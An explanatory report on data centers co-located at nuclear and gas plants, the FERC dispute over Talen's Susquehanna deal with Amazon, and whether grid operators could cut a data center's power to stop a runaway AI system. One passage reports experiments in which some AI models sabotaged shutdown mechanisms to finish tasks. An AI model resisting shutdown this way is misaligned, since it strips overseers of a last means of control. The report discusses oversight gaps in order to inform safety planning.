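# Data centers co-located behind the meter at nuclear and gas plants, and who can still disconnect them

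## How a data center is connected to a power plant, and what it means to disconnect it

A data center is a building, or group of buildings, full of computers. The largest ones now train and run artificial intelligence, and they use electricity on the scale of a power station. One example in Idaho National Laboratory's draft playbook on nuclear power for data centers (2026) is a 1.5-gigawatt training facility, which would use more power than most single reactors produce. Most data centers buy their power from the public grid, but some developers build beside a nuclear or gas plant and run a line straight to it. The industry calls this co-location and the data center a co-located load.

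Some people who worry about losing control of an AI system see cutting the data center's electricity as a last resort for stopping the system if software safeguards fail. If the power never crosses the public grid, the grid operator may not be able to cut it.

### From the generator to the server

A large plant's generator produces alternating current at roughly 20 to 30 kilovolts. A transformer raises the voltage, usually to more than 100 kilovolts, because less power is lost over long distances at high voltage. The current then enters a switchyard, where lines, transformers and circuit breakers meet. A circuit breaker is a switch that can interrupt the full current. Operators can open it by remote control, and protective relays (devices that measure current, voltage and frequency) can open it automatically.

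The plant's own equipment joins the public transmission system at the point of interconnection, past the switchyard. A revenue meter there records the electricity the plant delivers, and two industry terms refer to this meter. "Behind the meter" means on the plant's side of the point of interconnection. "Front of the meter" means supplied through the public grid, even if the user is next door to the plant.

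At the data center, the voltage comes down again in stages. Power passes through high-voltage switchgear, transformers, batteries that bridge short interruptions, and distribution units before reaching the server racks and cooling equipment. Breakers or switches at most of these stages can break the circuit, but different companies own them, which makes disconnection harder.

Generators on a grid turn in step, at 60 cycles a second in North America, and a plant that turns in step with them is synchronised. PJM operates the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states and the District of Columbia. In its guidance on co-located load, PJM (2024) describes a data center behind the point of interconnection as still "electrically connected and synchronized" to the transmission system, whether or not it ever draws grid power. An islanded site has no connection to the grid and has to keep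 its own frequency steady.

### Who does what on a grid

The transmission owner is the utility that owns the high-voltage lines and breakers. In much of the United States, it takes instructions from a grid operator, which balances supply and demand, plans new lines and runs the wholesale market. *RTO in America*, a public guide from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), lists six grid operators that FERC oversees, including PJM. ERCOT, which covers most of Texas, answers to the state's utility commission and legislature instead, because its grid is separate from those of other states.

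According to a FERC slide presentation, FERC regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales, while the states have jurisdiction over local distribution, retail sales, and generating facilities, including where they are built. The retail supplier sells power to the final user and sends the bill. According to the National Governors Association's *Electricity Markets*, customers in most of the Southeast, the Northwest and much of the West buy from the utility that serves their area, while competitive states let them choose a supplier. A supplier that only sells power has no breaker of its own with which to disconnect a customer.

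Co-location makes it unclear who fills the retail role, since a power plant may be selling directly to a user. In testimony to FERC on PJM's behalf, *Overview of Large Co-Located Load Issues*, Bresler (2024) cited a dispute in Maryland. An electric cooperative there maintained that only an "electric company" may serve retail customers, and Constellation, which owns nuclear plants, disagreed.

A power plant connects to the grid under a contract called an interconnection agreement. At the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where the plant's owner Talen has a deal with Amazon, the parties to that agreement are the plant, PJM and the transmission owner PPL, according to FERC's *Order Rejecting Amendments to Interconnection Service Agreement* (2024). The data center's owner is not a party, so PJM must exercise any control the agreement gives it over the data center through the plant.

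### Four ways to wire the site

| Arrangement | Normal source of power | If the plant stops | Whose breakers stand between generator and data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the meter, beside the plant | The public grid, to which the plant also contributes | The grid carries on supplying | The plant owner's, the transmission owner's and the data center's |
| Behind the meter, synchronised, with grid backup | The plant | The grid takes over, up to an agreed limit | The plant owner's and the data center's; the transmission owner's stand between the site and the grid |
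| Behind the meter, synchronised, barred from drawing grid power | The plant | Automatic equipment cuts the data center off, and it needs its own backup | The plant owner's and the data center's; the transmission owner's stand between the site and the grid |
| Islanded | The plant | On-site reserves, or nothing | The plant owner's and the data center's only |

The last column shows the usual division, based on where the point of interconnection lies. But individual agreements determine who owns and maintains each piece of equipment, and one company may own both the plant and the data center.

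Being next to a power plant makes little difference to a data center in front of the meter. Bresler explained in testimony that power reaches the data center whether the neighbouring plant or another one generated it, and an outage at the neighbouring plant does not interrupt its supply. The transmission owner can disconnect the data center much as it would any other large customer.

When a data center is behind the meter, the transmission owner's breakers are between the grid and the whole site, including the generator. Opening them disconnects the site from the grid but leaves the data center connected to the generator, which may or may not be able to keep running, depending on the plant.

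Sites barred from grid power depend on a protection scheme, which is automatic equipment that opens breakers when a set condition occurs. PJM's guidance required one wherever a co-located load had not bought firm transmission service, which is interrupted only as a last resort. Constellation described its version in slides published by ESIG, a grid engineering group. If the data center's demand exceeds its reactor's output, breakers open in less than three cycles, or a twentieth of a second. If the reactor goes out of service, the data center disconnects automatically. A manual breaker, normally open, allows a transfer to the plant's other reactor, but only with permission from Constellation or PJM. Closing it after a forced outage takes about 12 hours. At Susquehanna, a 2023 agreement made the plant, not the transmission owner, responsible for installing and operating the protection. Bresler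 warned that if the generator trips and the breakers fail to open, the data center could keep drawing power from a grid that was not planned to serve it.

The rules for this arrangement are changing. In December 2025, FERC directed PJM to require the customer serving a co-located load to choose among four kinds of transmission service, so the practice PJM described in 2024 may not apply to new sites there.

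Islanding a data center costs more than connecting it to the grid, at least with reactors. Idaho National Laboratory modelled the best mix of reactors for a data center using 1,000 megawatts. With the grid as backup, the best mix was a single 1,000-megawatt reactor, at $87 per megawatt-hour. Without backup, but with the option of selling surplus power to the grid, it was three 500-megawatt reactors at $95. Fully islanded, it was twenty-one 50-megawatt reactors at $103, because the site needs its own spare reactors. The figures leave out transmission and distribution costs, which would narrow the gap, and the laboratory advises reading them as trends.

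### Why developers want to be behind the meter

Developers co-locate data centers with power plants mainly for speed. A data center can be built in 18 to 24 months, while Idaho National Laboratory reports that interconnection in PJM has stretched from less than two years to more than eight. By November 2024, developers had asked PJM to study nearly 8.5 gigawatts of large loads beside existing generators. In a paper reported by Utility Dive, the Nuclear Energy Institute promoted co-location as a way for data centers to get carbon-free power "without lengthy delays". Bresler, more guardedly, called co-location's speed advantage an industry "perception".

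A data center with its own generation can sometimes connect to the grid without waiting for new lines. *Accelerating the Integration of New Co-located Generation and Loads* (Levitt, Pfeifenberger and Mohan, 2025), a study that the energy company Bloom Energy paid for, gives the example of a 500-megawatt data center in an area whose lines can import only 340 megawatts. If planners study the data center alone, they have to assume that a nearby generator may fail, and they find that the lines would overload, so the developer waits for new ones. If the site has its own generators to supply the other 160 megawatts, and controls at the point of interconnection hold imports to 340, the existing lines are enough.

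The other attraction is avoiding grid charges. Under the rules Bresler described in 2024, neither the generator nor a data center barred from grid power paid for transmission or for ancillary services such as reserves and voltage support. Joseph Bowring, PJM's independent market monitor, objected in the Washington Examiner's *AI's thirst for power presents major challenges to energy grid* that such a data center is "not paying its share" and that other customers make up the difference. PJM's guidance supports part of his objection, since a data center synchronised with the grid benefits from the grid's steadiness even while drawing no energy from it.

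### Load shedding and curtailment

Grid operators already have a procedure, called load shedding, for deliberately disconnecting users to keep the grid from collapsing. It happens either on instruction or automatically.

PJM's emergency manual (2026) calls disconnection by instruction a manual load dump. PJM's dispatcher has "absolute authority" to order load shed to preserve the system's reliability, but does not open the breakers. The order goes to the control rooms of the transmission owners and local distribution companies, whose staff must drop at least the requested megawatts within five minutes and keep them off until PJM cancels the order. In a shortage, PJM works out how much each zone must shed, and the local companies pick the circuits and rotate the cuts where they can. Their plans must recognise priority loads such as hospitals, police stations, gas compressors, telecommunication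 facilities and the outside power supply of generating stations, but the manual does not list data centers among them.

Automatic load shedding happens without an order. When demand exceeds supply, generators slow down and the frequency falls below 60 hertz. Relays on chosen circuits detect the fall and open breakers at preset frequencies. In PJM's Mid-Atlantic zone, they drop 10 percent of load at 59.3 hertz, another 10 percent at 58.9 and another 10 percent at 58.5. This is meant to stop the fall before generating stations begin to trip off, at 57.5 hertz according to the manual. NERC writes reliability rules for North American grids. Its standard *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding* describes such programs as a last resort and places duties on the companies that own or operate the relays, including transmission owners.

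Both methods act on circuits that the utilities control, and a data center on the plant's side of the point of interconnection would not normally be on one of those circuits. If the plant was exporting a surplus, cutting off the whole site would not help a grid that was short of power.

Curtailment, a milder measure, is an order to draw less power from the grid, and the customer decides how to comply. A data center can pause some of its work, or it can start its diesel generators and keep computing. Customers with non-firm service, which is cheaper or available earlier, agree to be interrupted first. Well before PJM cuts anyone off by force, it calls on customers who have agreed to reduce their use. In June 2026 it added a further step that comes before any voltage reduction or manual load dump. The American Public Power Association reports that PJM may now seek a federal order allowing data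 centers and other large loads to run their backup generators, and may then tell them to be ready to switch over within 15 minutes.

### What "able to disconnect" can mean

When people say that someone can or cannot disconnect a data center, they may be referring to whether a switch exists, whether someone has the legal authority to order it opened, or whether the people at the switch practise a procedure for opening it. A site can have one of these without the others.

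Every arrangement includes equipment that can cut power to the data center. Even an islanded site has breakers and plant controls that stop the generator. The arrangements differ in whether any of this equipment belongs to a company that takes orders from a grid operator.

PJM's manual ties the authority to shed load to system reliability. A data center running a dangerous program on a healthy grid does not threaten reliability, so on its face the manual gives no ground for disconnecting it.

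Manual load dumping has a five-minute limit, and companies should review their plans for it at least once a year. But PJM last shed load for lack of capacity in 1994, and the procedure for such a shortage specifies megawatts and zones rather than named customers. The protection schemes at behind-the-meter sites can disconnect a single data center, and they act faster than any dispatcher could. However, they respond to an electrical condition, so a person who wanted the computers off for some other reason would need a separate way to trigger the breakers.

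Even where all three are present, someone has to be willing to use them. Bresler told FERC that if a dedicated generator failed, there might be political and social pressure to keep power flowing to AI data centers that some consider important for national security or internet access.

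## The Talen–Amazon arrangement at Susquehanna and why FERC rejected its expansion

The Susquehanna nuclear plant in Luzerne County, Pennsylvania, has two reactors of 1,260 megawatts each. Talen Energy owns most of it and acts there through a subsidiary, Susquehanna Nuclear. When Talen brought a data center to the site, the plant's interconnection agreement had to change, and PJM had to file each change with FERC. The terms are therefore public, including who may cut off power to the data center and when.

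### From a study to a 300-megawatt connection

In April 2021, PJM filed an agreement under which Talen's subsidiary would pay for PJM to study how changes at the plant would affect the transmission system. According to FERC's 2024 order, Talen was already planning to connect the reactors to large data centers behind the meter.

PJM, PPL (the local transmission owner) and Talen's subsidiary then signed an amended interconnection agreement, which PJM filed in February 2023. It allowed up to 150 megawatts of data center load behind each reactor, or 300 in all. In exchange, the plant had to give up some of its capacity interconnection rights, which limit how much it can sell in PJM's capacity market. That market pays plants for being available. Talen's subsidiary also had to install and operate equipment to keep power from flowing from PPL's system to the data center, and to disconnect the data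 center if on-site generation failed. Nobody contested the agreement, and FERC's staff accepted it by letter in March 2023 without a vote by the commissioners.

In November 2023 one of the reactors had an unplanned outage, and the data center drew power from the grid for several hours. It had no right to that power, and the 2023 agreement had required protection against this flow, but no breaker stopped it. FERC records Talen's explanation that the data center should have drawn on the other reactor instead. Talen paid PPL's charges for the services used, changed the configuration and added equipment to prevent this from happening again.

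A smaller amendment followed in February 2024. It reduced the plant's capacity rights by 148 megawatts at one reactor to account for the data center, and by another 13 megawatts at each reactor for performance reasons. FERC's staff accepted it in May, again without opposition.

By then, a Talen affiliate, Cumulus Growth Holdings, had sold the data center campus to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, for $650 million, as Good (2024) reported on 4 March 2024. The campus had room for up to 960 megawatts of data centers, more than three times what the interconnection agreement allowed.

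### The terms PJM proposed in June 2024

On 3 June 2024, PJM asked FERC to approve another amendment, raising the limit from 300 to 480 megawatts. PJM had concluded that the plant could divert that much to the data center without materially affecting the transmission system. Its studies showed that diverting more would violate PJM's standards for delivering generation to customers unless the system was upgraded first. Talen aimed to supply 960 megawatts, enough for the whole campus.

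Little of the argument concerned the extra 180 megawatts. Most of the new text covered what would happen when a reactor stopped, and PPL wanted those provisions. According to FERC's summary, PPL said the existing agreement left a gap because, if a reactor tripped, a load that PPL and PJM had not been able to see would appear without notice and could draw power through the idle plant's equipment.

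According to the amendment, Talen's subsidiary had installed a protection scheme to close that gap. Talen explained that if generation was lost, redundant signals would open an isolation breaker and disconnect the data center from the grid. The subsidiary would also have to give PPL and PJM data on generator shutdowns and automatic trips on request.

Exelon and American Electric Power (AEP), which own utilities elsewhere in PJM, protested. They asked which equipment would do the separating and whether it would act automatically, and they pointed to the November 2023 outage. They also objected that utilities generally use such schemes as a stopgap while they build something sturdier, whereas Talen would rely on this one permanently. Constellation answered that relays can do the separating. It acknowledged that neither its own expert nor the one for Exelon and AEP had reviewed the details of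 the Susquehanna scheme, although PJM and PPL had.

Another clause prohibited equipment that would automatically switch the data center to the second reactor if the first failed. PJM wanted this because the second reactor's capacity had been sold to the grid. If that reactor began supplying the data center when the first tripped, the region would lose two sources of supply at once, possibly during a shortage. The clause also appears to have reversed the plant's earlier practice, since Talen said that in November 2023 it had intended the other reactor to take over.

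Talen could still use the second reactor as backup during planned and unplanned outages, but only with PJM's advance permission. PJM would first check what the region needed, and in some conditions Talen would have to buy replacement capacity for the grid before diverting any power. If PJM refused, the data center would have to wait for its own reactor to return to service or run on backup generators.

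This permission clause was the closest the amendment came to giving PJM control over the data center's electricity. It would have let PJM deny the data center one source of backup power after a reactor failed. But none of the clauses that PJM explained to FERC would have let it order the data center off while the reactor supplying it was running normally.

PJM also knew that it might have no contract with the operator of the data center's power lines. The amendment would therefore require Talen's subsidiary to supply the operator's contact details and to fix any breach of the terms by the data center's side. It would give PJM and PPL the right to review and approve changes to the configuration they had studied.

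### "Not Network Load"

The most disputed sentence in the amendment described the data center as "not Network Load". Network load is demand that a customer has formally designated for PJM's main transmission service. PJM has to include it when planning the grid, and the customer pays according to its demand during the hour of the zone's annual peak. The main alternative under PJM's tariff is point-to-point service, in which a customer reserves the right to move a set amount of power from one place to another.

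PJM told FERC that the sentence was a statement of fact, since no customer had designated the data center. In PJM's view, this meant the data center could not draw any energy or capacity from the grid without putting Talen's subsidiary in breach. PJM said it was not deciding whether the data center should pay for grid services, and the amendment reserved its right to seek charges later.

Exelon and AEP thought the sentence did decide the question. They argued that the tariff has two kinds of transmission service and that a load taking neither pays nothing. They cited a 2020 case in which FERC had refused to create a third kind for the passenger railway Amtrak. Talen replied that "behind the meter" means off the network, so there was no service to pay for. Who was right depends on whether a data center synchronised with the grid is using it even when it draws no power from it.

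### The $140 million

Exelon and AEP also estimated that other customers could lose up to $140 million a year. According to FERC's order, their witnesses, Reed and Powers, assumed a 480-megawatt data center with a load factor of 98 percent, meaning that its average demand is 98 percent of its peak, and calculated the cost of serving it under LP-5, one of PPL's retail rates. They included transmission, distribution, PPL's special surcharges, some services that PPL pays PJM for, and taxes. Such a data center would use about 4.1 million megawatt-hours a year, so the estimate works out to roughly $34 per megawatt-hour.

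Talen answered that this was the amount PPL would collect if the data center were its customer, and that PPL had at most missed an opportunity to earn it. PPL had built nothing to serve the data center, so there were no construction costs for other customers to pay. Talen's experts, Schatzki and Cavicchi, added that the calculation assumed the data center would take as much transmission service behind the meter as in front of it.

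PPL, which would have sent the bills, told FERC that the estimate overstated the effect on customers and dismissed it as a hypothetical charge to a hypothetical customer. Constellation argued that a fully isolated load creates no costs to shift to other customers. It also questioned the critics' motives, because utilities profit from adding transmission lines to their rate base, the investment on which regulators let them earn a return.

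Exelon and AEP replied that nobody had found an error in their calculation or offered a different one. They also argued that, as a matter of principle, every customer shares the cost of the grid, even one whose own connection adds very little to that cost.

Talen described the $140 million figure accurately. Nobody was billed this amount, and it would measure other customers' loss only if the data center would otherwise have connected to PPL's grid and serving it there would have cost nothing extra. The figure also covers all 480 megawatts, although FERC's staff had already accepted 300 of them. By simple proportion, the 180 megawatts in dispute account for about $52 million. Although $140 million is too high, the right figure is not necessarily zero. If the data center relies on the grid for steadiness and backup, as Exelon and AEP maintained, it owes something, but nobody in the case worked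 out how much.

PJM's independent market monitor was more worried that other nuclear plants would copy the deal. If every nuclear plant in PJM did so, it argued, energy prices would rise as cheap nuclear power left the market, and capacity prices would rise too. Talen's experts responded that a data center adds the same demand to the energy market wherever it connects. That is a good answer as long as the data center would be built anyway, which Talen assumed.

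### The decision of 1 November 2024

FERC settled none of this. It decided the case on a question about standard contracts.

Since 2003, FERC's Order No. 2003 has required transmission operators to offer one standard interconnection agreement to all generators larger than 20 megawatts, partly to stop utilities from favouring their own power plants. A grid operator may depart from the standard text only if it shows FERC that each change is necessary because of specific reliability concerns, novel legal issues or other unique factors. Showing that the new wording is as good or better is not enough. FERC calls this a "high burden" and expects few agreements to meet it.

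In August 2024, FERC's staff asked PJM how the new clauses met that test. PJM replied in September that this was the first arrangement of its kind between an existing nuclear plant and a large data center. As evidence that the issues were new, it noted that FERC had just called a conference on co-located loads and that NERC, the reliability body, had a task force on large loads. The argument was awkward because a problem studied by a national task force is unlikely to be specific to one plant in Pennsylvania.

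Commissioners Mark Christie and Lindsay See voted to reject the amendment, and Chairman Willie Phillips voted to accept it. The other two commissioners, Rosner and Chang, did not take part.

In FERC's order, the majority was not persuaded by PJM's claim that it had written the clauses for Susquehanna's particular circumstances. Many of the clauses closely followed PJM's general guidance on co-located load from April 2024, which came out after almost two years of stakeholder discussion had failed to produce any rules. The majority reasoned that if PJM meant to offer the same terms to everyone in the same position, nothing unique to Susquehanna could make them necessary. Other companies had already shown interest in similar deals. The majority accepted that the arrangement might be the first of its kind, but held that being first does not by itself make the issues unique.

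The majority's list of clauses that failed for this reason included the ban on automatic switching, the permission procedure for backup, the second reactor's duties as a source of capacity for the grid, and the phrase "not Network Load". It did not include the protection scheme. The majority found that PJM had not met its burden, so it declined to examine the rest of the amendment and acknowledged leaving "multiple important questions unresolved".

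The ruling was not based on anyone's power to disconnect the data center, and the majority made no finding on whether PJM had enough control over it. The ruling left the existing 300 megawatts in place because the amendments that FERC's staff had accepted in 2023 and 2024 were still in force.

If anything, the decision left PJM and PPL with less say over the site than the amendment would have given them. PJM lost the explicit right to refuse backup from the second reactor, and both lost the new right to trip data. PPL, which considered the existing agreement unreasonable, had warned FERC that rejecting the new one would put it and PJM in an "untenable position" on reliability.

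### What Christie and Phillips wrote

Christie wrote a separate opinion to stress how little the majority had decided. He noted that FERC had rejected the filing without prejudice, so PJM could try again, and said he had an open mind about co-location. The arrangement might be acceptable under the Federal Power Act, but PJM had not proved it. His main concern was that companies would use an approval as precedent for similar arrangements elsewhere, with what he called "huge ramifications" for reliability and consumers' bills. He relied heavily on the market monitor's warnings about what would happen if other nuclear plants did the same.

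Phillips, in dissent, called the decision "a step backward for both electric reliability and national security". He thought the exception was meant for first-of-its-kind arrangements like this one, and he saw no sign that PJM's guidance would apply to every co-located site. He would have accepted the amendment and required PJM to report regularly on the site's operation, including the disputed backup service. He pointed out that the majority was discarding protections that the local transmission owner believed would improve reliability.

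He also argued that FERC was putting the United States' lead in artificial intelligence at risk, since AI needed data centers and data centers needed reliable electricity. He said the country needed to keep that lead for national security. The majority replied that he had offered no details of how the order would harm either reliability or security, and Christie called the claim unproven.

Phillips made the stronger case on reliability, since he could point to specific clauses and to the utility that wanted them. His national security argument is weaker, because one refusal to add 180 megawatts at one plant, with an invitation to file again, is a small obstacle to American AI. The argument still shows that a senior regulator's instinct was to keep the power on at these sites.

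### Rehearing and the appeal

PJM did not try again, but Talen asked FERC to reconsider. In December 2024 FERC said it would not take up the request immediately, and Talen announced that it would go to court, according to TMIA's *Appeal of FERC Order on Data Center and Nuclear Plant*, a notice on a website about the Three Mile Island plant. Talen sued on 16 January 2025 in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court in New Orleans, according to E&E News' *Talen Energy sues over FERC's rejection of nuclear-powered data center*.

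FERC issued its full answer on 10 April 2025 and again rejected the amendment by two votes to one. By then Christie had replaced Phillips as chairman. Talen had argued that FERC should have asked only whether the clauses were necessary, and that it had made up an additional test of uniqueness. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Again Rejects Co-Located Load Increase Proposal at Nuclear Facility* (2025), FERC replied that it had always treated uniqueness as an essential part of the test. When Vistra, another power company, asked whether the ruling blocked similar agreements elsewhere, FERC confirmed that it did not, and that anyone could still file a non-standard agreement for a co-located load. Phillips dissented again, complaining of "unnecessary roadblocks" to an industry vital to prosperity and security.

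Exelon's utilities had tried to settle the network load question for all of PJM by proposing tariff changes that would require every load synchronised with the grid to take either network or point-to-point service. Phillips wrote in FERC's *Docket No. EL25-49-000 et al, ER24-2888-001 et al* that he had voted to reject the changes. FERC took up the matter itself in a separate case, and in December 2025 found PJM's tariff unjust and unreasonable because it lacked clear terms on co-located load, according to FERC's *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026).

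Talen's court brief of August 2025 argued that FERC had misapplied the test, according to Bloomberg Tax's *FERC Arbitrarily Rejected Amazon Nuclear Energy Deal, Court Told* (2025). FERC's October response, *Brief of Respondent Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2025), bases much of its case on the word "other". The permitted grounds are reliability concerns, novel legal issues "or other unique factors", and FERC argued that this wording requires the reliability concerns and legal issues to be unique as well. FERC also argued that a new kind of arrangement does not necessarily raise new legal issues, and that the ones Talen had named were questions of policy.

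Talen also complained that PJM had apparently withdrawn its guidance document in March 2025, so the text the majority had cited against the amendment was no longer in use when FERC ruled the second time. FERC answered that courts review a decision on the record as it stood when the agency made it, in this case November 2024, and that Talen should have asked FERC to reopen the record.

But FERC's first argument was that the court should not hear the case, because Talen had abandoned the arrangement it was suing over. If the case was still pending when the data center moved to its new connection, FERC wanted the court to dismiss it as moot. The outcome is unclear, as FERC's page for the case showed no ruling as of 6 October 2025 (FERC, 2025).

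### The 2025 contract and the move to the front of the meter

Talen and Amazon had found a way to expand without the amendment. On 11 June 2025 they announced a contract for up to 1,920 megawatts, four times the amount FERC had refused to allow behind the meter and about three-quarters of what the plant can produce. The contract runs to 2042, and Power Technology reported that deliveries would rise to the full amount by 2032. Some of the power could go to Amazon sites elsewhere in Pennsylvania.

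Under the new contract, the plant will send its output into PJM's grid, PPL will deliver electricity to the data center, and Talen will act as Amazon's licensed retail supplier, according to Power Magazine. The existing 300 megawatts were also to move to the front of the meter. Talen said this required no approval from FERC, according to Utility Dive.

Under this arrangement the disputed clauses have no effect, because the data center becomes an ordinary grid customer and pays for delivery, and it no longer matters whether it is drawing on a second reactor. Its power would pass through PPL's own breakers, and the loss of a reactor would no longer cut it off.

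Talen planned to switch the data center to a connection in front of the meter in spring 2026, once PPL's transmission system was ready and while one reactor was shut down for refuelling. Until then it would stay behind the meter. In late 2025 Talen told investors that construction at the site was moving at "an amazing speed" and that the site "has been electrified" (Talen Energy, 2025). These statements do not establish which side of the meter the electricity was coming from.

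It is unclear whether the switch took place on schedule. In Talen Energy's *TLN Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), executives mentioned transmission work affecting PPL's zone, but this may not have been the work the switch depended on. Talen Energy's *Talen Signs 750 MW Long-Term Capacity Agreement* (2026), a press release from November, still counts the Amazon contract towards the company's future earnings, which shows that the deal was still in place but doesn't establish whether the data center had moved. If the switch is complete, PPL can disconnect the data center without affecting the plant. If it is not, up to 300 megawatts may still be running under the older agreement, with Talen's subsidiary responsible for the equipment that separates the data center from the grid.

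## Three views on whether co-location puts a data center out of the grid operator's reach

Power companies, utilities and regulators have argued at length over co-located data centers, mostly about who should pay for the grid. The answer depends on how closely a data center is tied to the grid, which also affects whether a grid operator can shut it off. People who study AI emergencies have looked at the shutoff question directly, because some of their plans involve cutting a data center's electricity.

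These groups support three views. The first is that co-location takes away the ability to disconnect a data center. The second is that the grid provides a co-located data center with nothing that anyone could withdraw. The third is that a data center synchronised with the grid depends on it, whatever the contracts say.

### The ability to disconnect is lost

The breakers between the generator and a co-located data center usually belong to private companies, while PJM's load-shedding orders go to utilities.

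It may also be unclear who is responsible for the load. Users in PJM normally have a load-serving entity, a company that arranges their supply and deals with PJM on their behalf. According to FERC, Exelon and AEP objected that the amended Susquehanna agreement did not name one. Bresler told FERC that plant owners may be taking on operational duties as "an intermediary" between the grid and the data center, and asked the commission to consider whether dealing mainly with the plant was enough.

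The grid operator may not see the load. In the Susquehanna case, PPL described the data center's load as "previously invisible" to itself and PJM. According to Bresler, PJM also leaves these loads out of its demand forecast, and therefore out of its planning models. PJM told FERC that some plant owners, though not Talen, believed they could add a data center behind the meter without notifying PJM or the transmission owner. If they were right, a grid operator might not know there was a data center to disconnect.

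But PPL was worried about an unexpected draw on its lines, not about being unable to stop the data center. Its evidence shows that a utility can be unaware of a co-located load, but not that it would be powerless to act once it knew.

### Plans for stopping an AI system by cutting its power

The loss would matter most to people who want a way to stop an AI system that no longer obeys its operators. In an interview with Tucker Carlson, which The Daily Wire transcribed, Elon Musk proposed that governments have a contingency plan for shutting down power to AI server centers if the normal controls, such as administrator passwords, stopped working. "You can just cut the power," he said. When Carlson asked what should trigger the cut, Musk had no precise answer.

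Laboratory experiments partly support the worry about normal controls. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, describes more than 100,000 trials in which Schlatter and colleagues gave tasks to thirteen AI models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs to finish the task. Perez cautions that such scenarios are stylised, models often suspect a test, and nobody knows how common the behaviour is in real use. But he concludes that a reliable stop needs controls that the AI system cannot alter, disable or get around. A breaker opened by hand looks like a good candidate.

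*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) is by Barnett, Scher and Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt to frontier AI development. They treat cutting the power as the easy part, and write that shutting down data centers is "relatively technically straightforward" if an AI system is confined to them. They do not discuss data centers with their own power plants. They mention shutting down parts of the electrical grid only for a harder case, in which the AI system has spread to personal computers. They suggest further research on this option, as well as on electromagnetic pulse weapons (which disable electronics over a wide area) and cyber weapons, but are unsure that any of these would work.

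*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes a measure in which a data center's operator unplugs it from both its primary and backup power supplies to prove that the operator is keeping an agreement. Outsiders could check this by measuring how much power the site draws, as long as they also know how much it can generate for itself. Because the operator cuts its own power, the measure does not help against an operator who refuses.

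Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, lists power generation and distribution among the kinds of infrastructure that authorities should target to contain an AI system. In principle, that would include a private power plant. He puts shutting down power infrastructure in the most severe of three classes of response, in which authorities accept catastrophic damage to prevent an even worse outcome. He warns that losing power infrastructure could affect life-support equipment for billions of people. He therefore wants societies to prepare, including by giving people a physical means of shutting down energy infrastructure quickly.

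Gruetzemacher's concern about damage suggests that co-location could sometimes make a shutdown easier. Blacking out a region to stop one data center would hurt everyone there. If a plant supplies a single data center and has no connection to the grid, stopping the plant cuts off nobody else, but it would be difficult to get the owner to do it.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, examines three more drastic responses: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI built to fight the rogue one. Cutting electricity to data centers is not among them. The report assumes the AI system has already spread around the world, in which case disconnecting one site would achieve little. Another RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss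 of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), recommends better protection for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and stronger safety cultures at AI companies.

Cutting the power also requires knowing which building to disconnect. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise on a cyberattack by rogue AI agents, participants played senior American officials advising the president, and identifying who or what was behind the attack emerged as a key need. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that the simple case for an off switch assumes someone can identify the danger in time, trace it to equipment within reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. Co-location affects only whether the equipment is within reach.

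Much of the current work on stopping AI systems has little to do with electricity. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that blocks the credentials an AI agent needs to work. It also mentions a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security for chips that would run only with valid authorisation. Neither depends on how the data center gets its power.

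Other proposals do involve cutting electricity, but to protect the grid. AI Now Institute's *Retain the Right to Curb or Shut Down Energy During Citywide Emergencies* urges cities to reserve this right in their energy approvals for events such as heatwaves. It cites a proposal by state legislators in the PJM region to make service interruptible for data centers that join PJM's grid. Such a rule might not cover a data center that takes no service from the grid.

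Legislators concerned about AI risk have mostly placed shutdown duties on the people who run the computers. According to Perez, the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would make large AI developers maintain the ability to shut their systems down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so after a defined incident. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have extended a similar duty to operators of computing clusters. TechRound reported that a proposed amendment in Britain would require data center operators to have technical systems for complying with government shutdown orders and to hold emergency exercises. Duties like these apply equally to a data center on the grid and one beside a private gas plant. But they work only if the operator is willing and able to comply, and a power cut is supposed to be the fallback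 when it is not.

Few of these works cover on-site generation, so the claim that co-location removes the ability to disconnect a data center is not well established. It mainly points to a gap in the plans, which often depend on someone being able to cut the power but don't address who owns the breaker.

### There is no grid service to withdraw

Talen, Constellation and Vistra deny that the grid operator has lost anything. In filings that FERC summarised, they argued that a data center behind the meter does not use the grid. Talen said the Susquehanna data center had no right to be served by the grid, even by accident.

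Constellation and Vistra also argued that the arrangement falls under state jurisdiction. They said that the electricity sold to the Susquehanna data center neither comes from nor enters the interstate system, and that the lines carrying it never leave Pennsylvania. They accepted that FERC regulates the equipment connecting the plant to the grid, but argued that this authority covers only service to the generator and the measures needed to ensure that the data center gets no federally regulated service.

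Talen warned that if depending on a synchronised generator were enough to bring a data center under FERC's jurisdiction, every piece of electric equipment in the United States would become part of a "federalized grid".

Critics had asked how a data center could be separate from the grid when the reactor supplying it has to stay synchronised with the grid. Constellation pointed to the protective relays that disconnect the data center if the reactor stops. Its experts, Herling and Shanker, argued that a fully isolated data center does not use the grid's supporting services. Constellation said that only the generator might use those services, and that it would use just as much without a data center next door.

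*The Co-Lo Conundrum* (2024), a white paper by the law firm Wilkinson Barker Knauer, quotes Vistra complaining of "breathless rhetoric" from its opponents and calling the filing ordinary. It also quotes Constellation's Kathleen Barron saying of data center demand, "we cannot NOT fill this load". These companies were concerned that data centers would go without power, and none of their arguments was meant to help anyone switch one off. In the later dispute over PJM's rules, though, co-location developers argued that transmission owners can disconnect a facility by hand.

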